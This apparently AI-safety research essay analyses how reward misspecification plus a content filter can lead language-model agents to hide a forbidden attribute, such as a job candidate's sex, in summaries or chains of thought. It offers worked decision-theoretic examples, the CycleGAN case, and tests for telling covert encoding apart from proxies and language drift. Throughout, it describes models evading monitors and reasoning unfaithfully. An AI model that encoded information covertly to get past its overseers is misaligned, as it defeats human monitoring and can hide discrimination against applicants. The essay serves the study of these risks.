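# Hidden Encoding That Arises from Misspecified Rewards Rather Than an Instruction to Hide

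## How a reward can lead agents to hide information nobody asked them to hide

Steganography is the practice of hiding information inside a message that looks ordinary to an inspector. In the standard example, from Simmons (1984), two prisoners hide an escape plan in messages that a warden reads. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026) generalise from this in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, noting that steganography is usually a means to some other objective. In incidental steganography, an AI agent hides information although neither its designers nor its users set hiding as a goal. This happens when a badly chosen training reward favours passing on a certain fact, but a separate rule penalises the agent for mentioning it. The highest-reward message then carries the fact in a form the rule does not catch, so training selects for hiding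 even though nobody told the agent to hide anything and hiding itself is not rewarded.

### The screening case

A company sets up two AI agents to screen job applicants. The sender reads the whole application and writes a short summary. The receiver sees only the summary and predicts whether the company's recruiters hired that person. The developers train both agents by reinforcement learning (RL), which makes behaviour more likely when it earns more reward, and they reward the pair whenever the prediction matches the recruiters' decision.

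Now suppose the recruiters hired men more often than equally qualified women. The records then contain label bias, meaning that among equally qualified people, the recorded outcome depends on a protected characteristic. Knowing a candidate's sex improves the prediction even when the candidate's skills are fully known, so agents get a higher reward for passing it on. The developers wanted a tool that finds good candidates, but the reward favors one that reproduces old decisions. This is called reward misspecification, which means that a reward encourages something other than what its designers wanted. Many developers train a reward model on human ratings and use its score as the reward, and prejudice among the raters can then have the same effect as the recruiters' bias.

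The company may not hire by sex, so it adds a filter that deducts reward whenever a summary mentions the candidate's sex. The filter is an overseer, meaning a person, rule or other model that reads messages and blocks or penalises forbidden content. Sex is now a forbidden attribute, a fact available to the agent that it may not state or use.

A summary that states the candidate's sex helps the receiver predict biased decisions but incurs the penalty. A summary that leaves sex out avoids the penalty, but the receiver's predictions are less accurate. If a summary conveys sex in a way the filter does not recognise, the sender and receiver get the accuracy reward without the penalty. The filter removes the benefit of stating sex openly, but the accuracy reward still favours conveying it.

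The sender can learn to do this without planning it or understanding what the filter is for. During training it writes many summaries, and small features of their wording vary with the candidate's sex, at first perhaps by accident. When the receiver uses such a feature, its predictions improve slightly and the reward rises. RL then makes both the wording and the receiver's use of it slightly more common, which strengthens the correlation. *Steganography in Chain of Thought Reasoning*, an early forum post, attributes the general mechanism to optimisation pressure and freedom of wording. Developers train these systems towards an overall score on the final task, and almost any content can be phrased in many ways that a reader would take as equivalent. The screening case has both ingredients, along with a specific fact worth conveying and a specific penalty for conveying it openly, which the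 general account lacks. Without the label bias, the sender would gain nothing by conveying sex, whether openly or covertly.

Language models have learned covert messaging in this kind of training. *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard* (Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel, 2026) lists it among the behaviours already shown to emerge under RL against a monitor. *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision* (Skaf, Ibanez-Lissen, McCarthy and colleagues, 2025) describes multi-agent systems as adopting steganography spontaneously under pressure from their environment.

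The sender and receiver can also be the same agent at different moments. Many language models write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought (CoT), before they answer, and the later steps draw on the earlier ones. If an overseer reads the CoT and penalises certain content in it, the model acts as the sender to its own later steps. Skaf and colleagues study this case, where the reward is task success minus a penalty for what the CoT contains.

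### An image translator that kept more than it showed

A much older example is CycleGAN, an image-to-image translation system that renders a picture of one type in the style of another. The example involves no language, and nothing was forbidden. Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, trained the system on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps. One network, F, turns a photograph into a map, and a second, G, turns a map into a photograph.

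The training objective had two parts. The first used discriminators, networks that learn to tell real images from generated ones, to penalise generated maps and photographs that did not look real. The second, the cycle-consistency loss, penalised the difference between an original image and the same image after conversion to the other type and back. For a photograph x and a map y, it has the form ‖G(F(x)) − x‖ + ‖F(G(y)) − y‖, where F turns photographs into maps and G turns maps into photographs.

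These two demands conflict. A map leaves out the colour of roofs and the position of single trees, so a vast number of photographs correspond to the same map, and G could not determine from an ordinary map which one to restore. The designers hoped that requiring restoration would lead F to produce maps that captured the content of the scene well. Yet the restored photographs were nearly identical to the originals, including details that the maps did not appear to contain. In one case, a pattern of black dots on a white roof reappeared exactly, although the map showed that roof as solid grey.

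When Chu and colleagues amplified the contrast of the generated maps, they found faint variation in regions that look empty to the eye, and more of it than in real maps. They then tested whether G used this variation to restore the photograph. Adding noise with an amplitude of about 3 brightness levels out of 256, too little for a person to notice, changed the restored photograph almost as much as any amount of noise could. Compressing the map as a JPEG also destroyed the restoration, but smoother noise, spread across neighbouring pixels, had little effect. So most of the information about the photograph was in a weak, fine-grained signal rather than in the visible features of the map.

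The objective favoured a faint signal because the discriminators would have penalised visible roof dots for making the map look unrealistic, while leaving the dots out would have spoiled the restoration. Nobody had instructed F to conceal anything, and no overseer was searching the maps for hidden detail, though the discriminators did part of an overseer's job by accident. The receiving network, G, also changed during training, so that smaller changes to a map were enough to make it produce an arbitrary chosen photograph. Chu and colleagues interpret this as G cooperating by becoming easier to steer.

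The CycleGAN case supports the claim about incentives better than it supports any claim about language models. CycleGAN's training passes exact information back from the restored photograph to every pixel of the map, so F can find a workable signal by small steps. A language model under RL typically gets one score for a whole message, so a useful variation has to occur by chance before training can strengthen it. Still, the effect is recognized in image translation. *StegoGAN* (Wu et al., 2024) describes methods of the CycleGAN family as known to hide mismatched information in their output, and it presents a new translation method built around that fact. Chu and colleagues had earlier suggested a different remedy, giving the map an extra channel to carry the missing detail openly so that training would no longer favor hiding it.

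### Things that resemble it

Much of the research on steganography in language models concerns instructed hiding, where the experimenter asks for concealment or trains the model on examples of it. For instance, *Early Signs of Steganographic Capabilities in Frontier LLMs* (Zolkowski, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could pass encoded messages past a monitor. Such work measures a model's ability to hide information when someone wants it hidden. A model might be able to hide a candidate's sex but never do so because no reward led it to do so. Anwar and colleagues also distinguish schemes induced by prompting or fine-tuning from those that arise "more organically" in training against an overseer.

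Proxies, which are permitted facts that correlate with the forbidden attribute, are harder to classify. If the sender mentions that a candidate belongs to a netball club, the receiver may well predict fewer hires, and the result can be just as unfair to her as if the summary had stated her sex. But the sentence conveys this information through its plain meaning, so the overseer can see the mention of the club and decide whether to allow it. A message is steganographic when it conveys more about the attribute than its permitted content would. The distinction is not always sharp. Suppose the sender mentions hobbies only for women. Each hobby is a permitted fact, but whether a summary includes one now conveys the candidate's sex, and an overseer who reads one summary at a time cannot notice this.

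Unfaithful reasoning leaves an overseer equally uninformed, but for a different reason. Schulz and colleagues use the term for a CoT that does not match the model's real reasoning. For example, a single agent might read the full application, let the candidate's sex influence its decision, and then write that it based the decision on years of experience. That explanation contains nothing to decode, because sex influenced the decision without passing through the text. In steganography the text is load-bearing, meaning that the model needs its exact content to reach its answer, so rewording it may break the code and change the decision. Rewording an unfaithful explanation does not affect the decision.

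Schulz and colleagues distinguish steganographic messaging, in which a model hides information it already has, from steganographic reasoning, in which it carries out a hidden computation inside text that seems to be about something else. They also describe encoded reasoning, which is illegible but not disguised as innocuous text. The screening case needs only messaging, because the sender knows the candidate's sex from the application and has to convey only that fact. This is much less demanding than hiding a long calculation.

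The remaining case is language that merely drifts away from normal human language, which researchers noticed in agents trained on a reward well before the current generation of models. In *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, Lee and colleagues (2019) fine-tuned two translation agents that communicated through English. They found dramatic drift and argued that it should be expected whenever the reward is about something other than language. In *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, Lazaridou and colleagues (2020) sorted drift into types. The most basic is structural drift, a loss of fluency and grammar, which they measured by the probability that a separately trained language model assigns to the message.

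Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, formally analyze this phenomenon in reasoning models trained with a reward that depends only on whether the final answer is correct. They define drift as the expected divergence between the model's output and a fixed distribution of human language. Because the reward doesn't depend on how the chain of thought is worded, they prove that training places no upper limit on drift, whereas fine-tuning on a fixed set of example texts does. After they trained one small model on school mathematics problems, it confused the price of a dog with the price of grooming it when restating a problem in its own words. The theorem shows how much drift the reward permits, but not how much a given training run will produce. In their experiments, drift was associated with tasks the model could not do before training.

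Drift lowers monitorability, which is how well a reader of the CoT can tell what the model is doing. Sullivan and Koller's result involves no penalty and no forbidden attribute, so it shows that text can become unreadable to an overseer even when nothing in the reward favours unreadability. *Hidden Reasoning in LLMs*, a forum post that proposes a taxonomy of such cases, asks people to stop calling drift steganography. On this evidence, the request is reasonable. In its taxonomy, steganographic text looks monitorable but carries additional meaning, whereas drifted text is visibly odd.

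### Four tests

A claim of incidental steganography has to survive four tests, and the evidence for each is of a different kind.

The first condition is that the message must carry information about the forbidden attribute beyond what its legitimate content carries. Let A be the attribute, M the message and C the permitted facts that the message states. The test requires that I(A; M | C) > 0, where I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. This means that someone who has read the summary can guess the candidate's sex better than someone who has only a list of the permitted facts in it. *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe et al., 2019) describes a weaker condition for artificial agents, called positive signaling, which an agent meets when its messages correlate with what it observes or intends to do. Every useful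 summary of a candidate meets that condition, so the test relies mostly on conditioning on C to tell hidden encoding from ordinary summaries. Conditioning on C also excludes ordinary proxies, but people may disagree about what belongs in C. If the choice of topics counts as permitted content, the test will miss the hobby code.

The receiver must also use what the message carries. An informative message proves little by itself because, as the survey *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020) points out, the receiver could be ignoring it. Lowe and colleagues call the receiver's side positive listening, meaning that the receiver behaves differently with the message than with a blank in its place. This test is again too lenient for the screening case, because any sensible receiver reacts to a summary. A suitable test must change only the suspect part, hold the permitted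 facts fixed, and check whether the prediction changes. The noise added to CycleGAN's maps was an intervention of this type, since it left the visible map as it was and ruined the restored photograph. Schulz and colleagues do something similar with text when they corrupt one value in a hidden trace and check whether the error carries forward.

Selection is the hardest to show because the reward must have caused the hidden signal. A single training run cannot establish this, since correlations between wording and attribute also arise from drift or from habits the model had at the outset, but comparison runs can. One run keeps the penalty and removes the label bias, and the hidden signal should then fade because the sender no longer gains anything from it. Another keeps the bias and removes the penalty, so the sender can state the attribute openly. In *The Obfuscation Atlas*, researchers trained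 models against a deception detector in a coding environment where models tend to cheat by hard-coding the answers to tests. Some models escaped the detector because their internal representations had drifted during RL. This drift occurred with or without a penalty, so looking only at the penalised runs would have led to the wrong conclusion that the penalty caused it.

Finally, the overseer has to miss it. Whether this holds depends on the overseer, and a summary that gets past a list of banned words may not get past a careful human reader. The classical definition asks for more, namely that hidden messages be statistically indistinguishable from a known stock of innocent ones. Anwar and colleagues object that for the reasoning of language models no such stock exists, because assembling it would already require knowing which texts are innocent. They propose to compare outcomes. Alongside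 the receiver they place a Sentinel, a trusted agent of similar ability that does not know the code, and they measure how much the message improves each agent's performance on the task. The steganographic gap is the difference:

Δ = I_rec − I_sen

Here I_rec is the receiver's gain from seeing the message and I_sen is the Sentinel's. If a summary raises the receiver's accuracy by ten percentage points and the Sentinel's by six, the gap is four points, so two fifths of the receiver's gain is unavailable to the Sentinel.

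The choice of Sentinel matters a good deal in hiring. A receiver trained on biased records has learned to associate netball with rejection, but a Sentinel that has never seen those records has not, so an ordinary proxy such as netball would produce a positive gap even without a hidden code. Training the Sentinel on the same records, with summaries from another source, removes most of that problem. Drift can also produce a gap. Sullivan and Koller found that separate training runs on the same data, starting from the same model, drift in different directions. An agent from outside the run may therefore get less out of a message than the receiver does, even if the message has nothing to do with anyone's sex.

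## When hiding a forbidden attribute becomes the best policy

In the screening case, whether a hidden code is the best policy depends on how much reward the agents gain by conveying a candidate's sex and how much the filter's penalty takes away. Anyone who knows the hiring records, the scoring rule and the penalty can calculate both amounts. Fairly small changes to any of the three can create or remove the pressure to hide the attribute.

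### What the attribute is worth

The value of an attribute is the best expected reward the agents can reach with it minus the best they can reach without it:

V(A) = max E[R], with A available to the receiver − max E[R], with A unavailable

In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) apply this idea from decision analysis to trained AI systems. They call an observation material if removing it lowers the best attainable reward. V(A) is never negative, because the agents can always ignore the attribute. A signal S that only partly reveals A, such as a turn of phrase that usually indicates the candidate's sex, has a value V(S) defined in the same way.

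Now suppose the filter deducts p from the reward whenever it flags a summary. To get the full benefit of mentioning A, the sender would have to mention it in a share m of its summaries. If the sender uses a code instead, the filter flags a share f of all summaries. Using the code then beats both silence and open mention if V(A) > 0, V(A) < pm and V(S) > pf. That is, the attribute has some value, the expected penalty for mentioning it exceeds that value, and the code's value exceeds its own expected penalty. If the filter also sometimes flags summaries that neither mention nor encode A, silence is penalized too, so f should count only the extra flags that the code causes.

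### A worked example

Let Q be 1 for a qualified candidate and 0 for an unqualified one, and let A be 1 for a man and 0 for a woman. Q and A are independent and evenly split, so each of the four groups makes up a quarter of the candidates. The recruiters hired them at these rates:

| | Men (A = 1) | Women (A = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified (Q = 1) | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Unqualified (Q = 0) | 0.3 | 0.1 |

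Every summary states Q, and the agents earn 1 when the receiver's prediction matches the record and 0 when it doesn't.

If the receiver has no information about the candidate's sex, its best policy is to predict "hired" for qualified candidates, 65% of whom are hired, and "rejected" for unqualified candidates, 20% of whom are hired. These predictions are right 65% and 80% of the time, respectively, so the expected reward is 0.725.

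Knowing the candidate's sex changes just one of these predictions. The recruiters rejected 60% of qualified women, so the receiver does better to predict rejection for them, which raises its success rate in that group from 40% to 60%. Qualified women are a quarter of all candidates, so the reward rises by V(A) = 0.05, to 0.775. Knowing an unqualified candidate's sex does not raise the reward because rejection is the better guess for both sexes, even though recruiters hired unqualified men three times as often as unqualified women.

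If the filter deducts 0.3 for each flagged summary, the sender can mention sex only for qualified women, where it changes the decision, and the receiver can take no mention to mean a man. The penalty still applies to a quarter of the summaries, which lowers the average reward by 0.075, to 0.700. Never mentioning sex gives 0.725, and it is the better policy whenever the penalty is above 0.2.

A code can do better than both. For example, the sender's choice of wording might match the candidate's sex 90% of the time, with errors equally common for men and women. Of the qualified candidates described in the "woman" wording, 90% are women and 10% are men, so the recruiters hired 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 45% of them. The receiver predicts rejection for this group and is right 55% of the time. For the "man" wording, it predicts hiring and is right 85% of the time. Across all candidates, the reward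 is 0.750, which is 0.025 more than with silence. The code therefore earns a higher reward than silence as long as the filter flags fewer than 0.025 / 0.3 = 8.3% of all summaries. If the sender uses the code only for qualified candidates, half of the summaries carry it, so the code keeps its advantage as long as the filter flags fewer than one in six of those.

A harsher penalty lowers this limit without changing the code's value. At a penalty of 1, the code survives only if the filter flags fewer than 2.5% of summaries. Even under a milder penalty, a code can beat open mention. At 0.15, open mention yields 0.7375, which beats silence, but a code that the filter never catches yields 0.750. The condition V(A) < pm is thus stricter than necessary. In this example, an undetected code beats open mention at any penalty above 0.1.

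### How reliable the code must be

Let r be the probability that the code matches the candidate's sex, with r between 0.5 (chance) and 1. Among qualified candidates described in the "woman" wording, the hiring rate is 0.9(1 − r) + 0.4r = 0.9 − 0.5r. The receiver gains from the code only by switching its prediction for these candidates to "rejected", which helps only if their hiring rate is below one half. This requires r > 0.8, and above that point the gain is (r − 0.8)/4.

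A code that is right 80% of the time or less tells the receiver something about the candidate but does not increase the receiver's reward, because it never changes the decision. At 70%, for instance, recruiters hired 55% of the qualified candidates marked as women, so "hired" remains the better guess whichever wording appears.

De Lara and Gossner (2019) prove a general version of this in *Payoffs-Beliefs Duality and the Value of Information*. Their confidence set is the set of beliefs at which every choice that was optimal beforehand remains optimal. Information has positive value if and only if it sometimes moves the decision-maker's belief outside that set. For a qualified candidate in the example, the confidence set contains every belief that puts the probability that the candidate is a woman at 80% or less.

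Put this way, the threshold concerns how reliably a particular summary reveals the candidate's sex, which a code's average accuracy measures poorly. Suppose the sender lists hobbies for one in ten qualified women and never for men. Guessing the sex of qualified candidates from this code is right only 55% of the time. But when hobbies do appear, the candidate is certain to be a woman, so the receiver switches its prediction and the reward rises by 0.005. In general, if a feature appears in a share a of summaries of qualified women and b of summaries of qualified men, predicting rejection whenever it appears adds 0.05a − 0.2b. The feature must be more than four times as common for women to raise the reward, because a wrong switch for a man loses four times as much as a correct switch for a woman gains. If a cue appears only for women, each appearance adds 0.2 on average, so at a penalty of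 0.3 the filter could catch nearly two thirds of appearances and the cue would still raise the reward.

The sharp cut-off at 80% also depends on the example having only two levels of qualification. If the recruiters had hired 70% of qualified men and 30% of qualified women, the receiver would be indifferent about qualified candidates as a whole, so a slight hint would determine its decision. A code right only 60% of the time would then be worth 0.02. Real applicants' qualifications vary by degree, so some applicants will be close to that point of indifference. A weak code can earn a little reward from them even if it is useless for everyone else.

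### Rewarding probabilities instead of decisions

Developers can instead ask the receiver for the probability that the recruiters hired the candidate, and set the reward to the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome. Any signal S that adds information about the hiring record Y beyond the qualification Q then increases the expected reward. The increase is I(Y; S | Q), the conditional mutual information between the signal and the record given the qualification.

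*From Association to Decision Value* (2026), a study of how to choose training data for robots that follow instructions, gives a short derivation. The expected loss of any forecast equals the entropy (built-in uncertainty) of the true distribution plus a nonnegative term that measures how far the forecast is from the truth. The best forecast makes that second term zero. Its expected loss is then H(Y | Q) without the signal and H(Y | Q, S) with it, so the signal reduces the loss by I(Y; S | Q). This reduction is zero only if the signal reveals nothing about the record beyond what Q already reveals.

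For codes with symmetric errors, the worked example gives these gains before penalties:

| Code matches sex | Gain, right-or-wrong scoring | Gain, logarithmic scoring (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 55% of the time | 0 | 0.0012 |
| 60% | 0 | 0.0049 |
| 80% | 0 | 0.045 |
| 90% | 0.025 | 0.081 |
| 100% | 0.05 | 0.130 |

The two columns are in different units, so only their shapes are comparable. The shapes depend on how the best attainable reward changes with the receiver's belief that the candidate was hired. Under right-or-wrong scoring, the plot of reward against belief is two straight lines that meet at a belief of one half, and a signal that only moves beliefs up or down along one of these lines leaves the average reward unchanged. Under logarithmic scoring, the plot curves everywhere, so any signal that moves beliefs raises the average reward.

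The argument does not depend on using a logarithm. *Justification of Logarithmic Loss via the Benefit of Side Information* (Jiao, Courtade and colleagues, 2014) requires that lossless reprocessing of the thing to be predicted never increase the benefit of a signal. With three or more possible outcomes, only mutual information satisfies this requirement, up to a constant factor. With two outcomes, as in a hiring record, any symmetric convex function satisfies it, including both of those plotted above. Squared error also curves everywhere, so a developer who rewards the receiver by squared error creates the same pressure towards weak codes.

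The scoring rule affects whether training can develop a code gradually. RL changes a model in small steps, and an accidental correlation between wording and sex is likely to be weak at first. Under right-or-wrong scoring with a receiver that has settled on its best predictions, improving a symmetric code from 50% to 80% does not raise the reward. Training would need to reach a strong code through luck, drift, or a rare one-sided cue like the hobbies. Under logarithmic scoring, each small improvement raises the reward, so training can build a code up from a weak correlation.

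Reward barely rises at the start of that path, though. De Lara and Gossner show that when the best action varies smoothly with belief, the value of information is essentially quadratic in how far beliefs move. In the table, doubling a code's edge over chance from five to ten percentage points quadruples the gain. *Expanding Multi-Market Monopoly and Nonconcavity in the Value of Information* (2021) credits Radner and Stiglitz (1984) with an influential argument that returns to information can increase in this way. Such small gains are also hard to detect when rewards are noisy. In the example, the logarithmic score has a standard deviation of about 0.65 bits across candidates, so it would take nearly 300,000 candidates for the average gain from a 55% code to equal one standard error. Scoring the same candidates with and without the cue would cut this to about 2,400. *From Association to Decision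 Value* cautions that its derivation concerns ideal predictors and is not a theorem about optimisation.

There are also reasons to expect the flat region under right-or-wrong scoring to be less of an obstacle in practice. If the receiver starts by guessing, RL pushes it towards predicting "hired" for all qualified candidates, but pushes harder where the "man" wording appears, because those predictions succeed more often. For a time, the receiver's predictions therefore depend on the wording, and the sender can increase its reward by making the wording more consistent. Developers also often add a term that keeps a model close to its starting point. This leaves the receiver's answers partly random, so weak cues can shift their probabilities slightly.

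Theoretical work on signalling games suggests that a code can emerge more easily than it does in the screening task. *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games* (2025) describes a basic game with two equally likely states, two arbitrary messages and two actions, in which reinforcement for each choice accumulates like balls in an urn. Neither action is a better default, so any correlation between state and message is useful at once. The screening receiver already has a good default for qualified candidates, so a code has to be strong enough to override it.

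### Biased records without any pressure

Suppose the recruiters had hired 55% of qualified women instead of 40%, with the other rates unchanged. Qualified men, at 90%, would still have been hired far more often. But "hired" would be the better guess for qualified candidates of both sexes, and "rejected" for unqualified ones. The expected reward would be 0.7625 whether or not the receiver knew the candidate's sex, so V(A) would be zero. Under right-or-wrong scoring, even a perfect code that no filter could detect would add no reward.

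So label bias does not create pressure by itself. Under right-or-wrong scoring, the bias must be large enough to put the hiring rates of equally qualified men and women on opposite sides of one half, so the size of measured hiring gaps matters. Under logarithmic scoring, knowing the candidate's sex still improves the score by 0.082 bits on the same records.

When right-or-wrong scoring does create pressure, it tends to produce more discrimination than the records contain. *Why Fair Labels Can Yield Unfair Predictions* (Ashurst, Carey and colleagues, 2022) measures this as introduced total variation, the gap between two groups in a model's predictions minus the gap in the records. In the original example, the recruiters hired 60% of men and 25% of women, a gap of 35 percentage points. A receiver that knows everyone's sex predicts hiring for half of the men and none of the women, a gap of 50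 points. A receiver that reports accurate probabilities reproduces the 35-point gap.

Ashurst and colleagues give a more extreme case, in which a model uses a candidate's degree to predict whether they will pass a hiring test. Mathematicians pass 51% of the time and statisticians 49%, and 80% of the men but only 20% of the women studied mathematics. Men's and women's pass rates therefore differ by about one percentage point. A model scored only on whether each prediction is right or wrong predicts that every mathematician will pass and every statistician will fail, which makes the gap in predicted pass rates 60 points.

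### When a filter acts as a penalty

The calculations so far assume that the filter subtracts from the reward when it flags a summary, but it could respond in several other ways, which affect learning differently. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026), a study of models that exploit flaws in their rewards, compares two responses. One is a penalty that by default equals the whole reward for a correct answer, which would be p = 1 in the worked example. The study's threshold for a flag allowed about 5% false alarms, so a silent sender would also sometimes be penalized.

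If the developers instead give a rejected summary no reward, this has nearly the same effect as a large penalty. The 90% code then yields 0.75(1 − f), which exceeds 0.725 as long as the filter flags fewer than 3.3% of summaries.

The other method in the monitor study is screening, which leaves flagged samples out of the reward-driven part of the update. Training then neither rewards nor punishes a flagged summary, although a separate term still keeps the model near its starting point. Screening therefore gives open mention of the attribute no reinforcement, but it also removes the penalty for a detected code. Coded summaries that pass the filter earn 0.750 on average and silent ones 0.725, so training favours the code at any detection rate below 100%, though more slowly when the filter catches more.

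Retrying has a similar effect if training follows. Suppose the system discards a rejected summary, asks the sender for another draft, and keeps a log of the drafts that passed. If developers later fine-tune the sender on logged drafts that led to correct predictions, they select for summaries that inform the receiver and get past the filter. This is rejection sampling, which the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls one of the most widely used and least documented methods in its field. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2025) formalizes the version with a pass-or-fail check, in which the model learns to imitate the samples that pass. That objective contains no penalty, but discarded samples contribute nothing and passing samples become more likely, much as if they had earned rewards of 0 and 1.

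This kind of selection can strongly affect what a model learns. *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025) found that, on reasoning tasks, training only on positively rewarded samples was competitive with the standard RL algorithms GRPO and PPO. A developer could therefore believe that a filter only cleans up the output when the training loop is using it as part of the reward.

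Redaction can also make a code the best policy without a penalty. If the filter deletes any mention of sex before the summary reaches the receiver, and the agents are still trained on prediction accuracy, open mention earns 0.725, the same as silence, while a code earns 0.750.

A filter does not encourage hidden encoding unless something learns from its decisions. If developers train the agents without the filter, freeze them and add it only in use, the sender does not adapt to it. The sender may still convey sex through habits it learned earlier, but the filter did not select for them. It can select for such habits if the developers save the filtered output and train the next version on it.

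### What causal diagrams can rule out

The hiring rates are often unknown before a system exists, but Everitt and colleagues show how much one can infer without them. They draw a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects, and mark the agent's decision and its reward. An observation cannot have value if it is independent of the reward once the decision and the agent's other observations are known. They also prove that, for a single decision, if the diagram does not rule out value, some set of numbers consistent with the diagram makes the observation valuable.

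The main example is a university that predicts applicants' grades. Race influences which high school a student attends, and the school influences the grade, while gender influences neither. A predictor that sees the school responds to race indirectly, but knowing race would not improve its predictions, because the school already provides all the relevant information. If the university withholds the school, the predictor stops responding to race, but knowing race would then improve its predictions.

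This also applies to the screening case, where an overseer may remove proxies such as the netball club from the summaries along with explicit mentions of sex. If the club was helping the receiver predict biased decisions, removing it takes away a visible substitute for sex and can make a hidden one more valuable.

Diagrams can also reveal pressure where there is no label bias. In another example from Ashurst and colleagues, a model uses the result of an initial test to predict whether students will pass the final test of a music course. Men and women are equally talented and pass the final test equally often, but 10% of highly talented women fail the initial test and no highly talented men do. A student's sex therefore helps predict whether someone who failed the initial test will pass the course. For women who failed it, the best estimate of their chance of passing rises from about 10% to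 14% when the model can use their sex.

The earlier observation that the sender gains nothing from conveying sex when labels are unbiased holds only if the receiver fully knows the candidates' skills. If a summary reports a biased measure of skill, a candidate's sex can be worth conveying even with unbiased labels. In the music example, conveying it makes the predictions fairer to women as a group. Ashurst and colleagues prove that giving a model the sensitive attribute removes any incentive to widen the group gap, provided the scoring rule rewards accurate expected values. A blanket ban on mentioning sex could therefore create pressure to encode sex covertly when using it openly would have reduced the disparity.

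Diagrams cannot show that an incentive exists in a particular system, or how strong it is. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not help compare the strength of incentives. The two versions of the worked example, with hiring rates of 40% and 55% for qualified women, have the same diagram, yet under right-or-wrong scoring sex is worth 0.05 in one and nothing in the other. Ashurst and colleagues sampled 1,000 random models whose diagrams allowed introduced unfairness. Under right-or-wrong scoring, only 20% had more than 0.01 of it.

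### From one decision to two agents

The results of Everitt and colleagues cover a single decision, but the screening case has two, since the sender chooses a summary and the receiver chooses a prediction. Assuming a fixed policy for one agent reduces the problem to a single decision, but the result is misleading here. The sender gains nothing by varying subtle wording with sex if the receiver ignores it, and the receiver gains nothing by attending to wording that does not vary with sex. Neither agent then has an incentive to change alone, although the pair could earn up to 0.05 more by changing together. Silence about sex can therefore be stable without being the best joint policy, and calculating the best policy does not establish that training will move the agents away from silence.

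Carey, Lee and Evans (2024), in *Toward a Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Insoluble Decision Problems*, analyse problems in which a later decision lacks relevant information that was available to an earlier one. Their simplest case is structured almost like the screening case. The first decision can depend on the result of a coin flip, the second can depend only on the first decision, and the reward is 1 if the second decision matches the coin. If the first decision copies the coin and the second copies the first, the reward is always 1. If the second cannot depend on the first, the average reward is at most 0.5. Existing criteria could not settle whether a message can have value in this diagram, and the example proves that it can. The paper then extends the result to a wide class of diagrams.

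Their proof also shows that a message's capacity matters. In one construction, a one-bit decision could pass on everything a later decision needed, which made another observation redundant. To restore that observation's value, they had to make the unknown quantity larger than the message could carry. In the screening case, a candidate's sex, as the records encode it, takes one bit, and a paragraph of free text has room for far more. The obstacles to a code there are the filter and the difficulty of learning, rather than capacity, and the coin example has no filter at all. A penalty can be added to the diagram as an arrow from the message to the reward, but whether the code then increases the total reward depends on the numerical values.

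Since the sender and receiver share one reward, one can also treat them as a single decision-maker that forgets the application after writing the summary. This is called imperfect recall in decision theory. *What You Earn from What You Learn* (2026) defines perfect recall as never confusing situations that differ in what the decision-maker previously observed or did.

A single agent with a CoT differs from two agents because it can usually still read the application when it gives its answer. A penalty on mentioning sex in the CoT therefore favours unfaithful reasoning over a code. The CoT needs to carry the attribute only if later steps cannot otherwise get or use it, for instance because another system passes on the reasoning without the application.

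### Learning through proxies

Research on algorithmic fairness had found a related problem in models with no sender. According to *On the Direction of Discrimination* (2018), a model that never receives a sensitive attribute can still discriminate if the attribute is useful for prediction and the model can roughly infer it from other variables. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, studied what happens when developers use the attribute during training to equalise outcomes between groups but withhold it from the finished model.

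In the simplest case, the other features x fully determine the protected attribute z, so that z = g(x) for some function g. Any rule f(x, z) that uses the attribute then has an equivalent, f(x, g(x)), that formally does not. A sufficiently powerful model will reconstruct the attribute because doing so best satisfies the objective.

Lipton and colleagues simulated 2,000 job candidates whose features only partly revealed their sex. Past hiring had depended only on work experience, which averaged about 11 years for men and 5 for women. The women also tended to have longer hair. A model trained to equalise hiring rates without seeing anyone's sex did so by favouring long hair. It rejected several short-haired women with more than 12 years of experience who would previously have been hired, and it accepted some long-haired men with too little experience.

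They also used records of about 9,000 applicants to a graduate programme, and simulated past discrimination by relabelling a quarter of the admitted women as rejected. The available features predicted gender only weakly, with an AUC of 0.59, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Even so, the equalising method changed some decisions according to how male or female an applicant's record looked. The affected applicants tended to be close to the boundary between admission and rejection, where the worked example suggests a weak signal would matter.

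In these experiments, the developers' requirement of equal outcomes pushed the models to infer gender, whereas in the screening case, unequal records make gender useful to the agents. In both cases, if the objective still favours using a withheld attribute and other inputs reveal it, a good enough learner will use those inputs.

In these experiments, hair length was a fixed fact about each candidate, and no part of the system could make it a better indicator of sex. With two agents, the sender chooses the receiver's inputs. Lipton and colleagues considered it unlikely that ordinary features would reveal a protected attribute perfectly, but a sender and receiver that train together can move towards that situation, with the receiver using g to read the code. The nearest equivalent in their paper is a warning that withholding the attribute gives practitioners a reason to add features that predict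 it but are irrelevant to the outcome, since these would improve the model's performance. In the screening case, the sender can supply such features itself.

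## Experiments that penalise what a model writes

The calculations for the screening case predict that a code will arise when a task rewards certain information and writing that information openly is penalised. Researchers have tested versions of this setup on single language models by rewarding success at a task while penalising parts of the chain of thought. None of the experiments below involves job candidates or a protected characteristic, so they are relevant to the screening case only because they share its incentives.

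### One model in both roles

A model that writes a CoT acts as the sender to its own later steps. It can usually reread its whole prompt, so it doesn't need to repeat facts from the prompt in the CoT. But it might have to write down an intermediate result if it cannot recompute that result when it needs it. Experimenters therefore need problems with several steps, and the model ends up disguising part of its own working, whereas the screening sender would disguise a fact that it read in the application.

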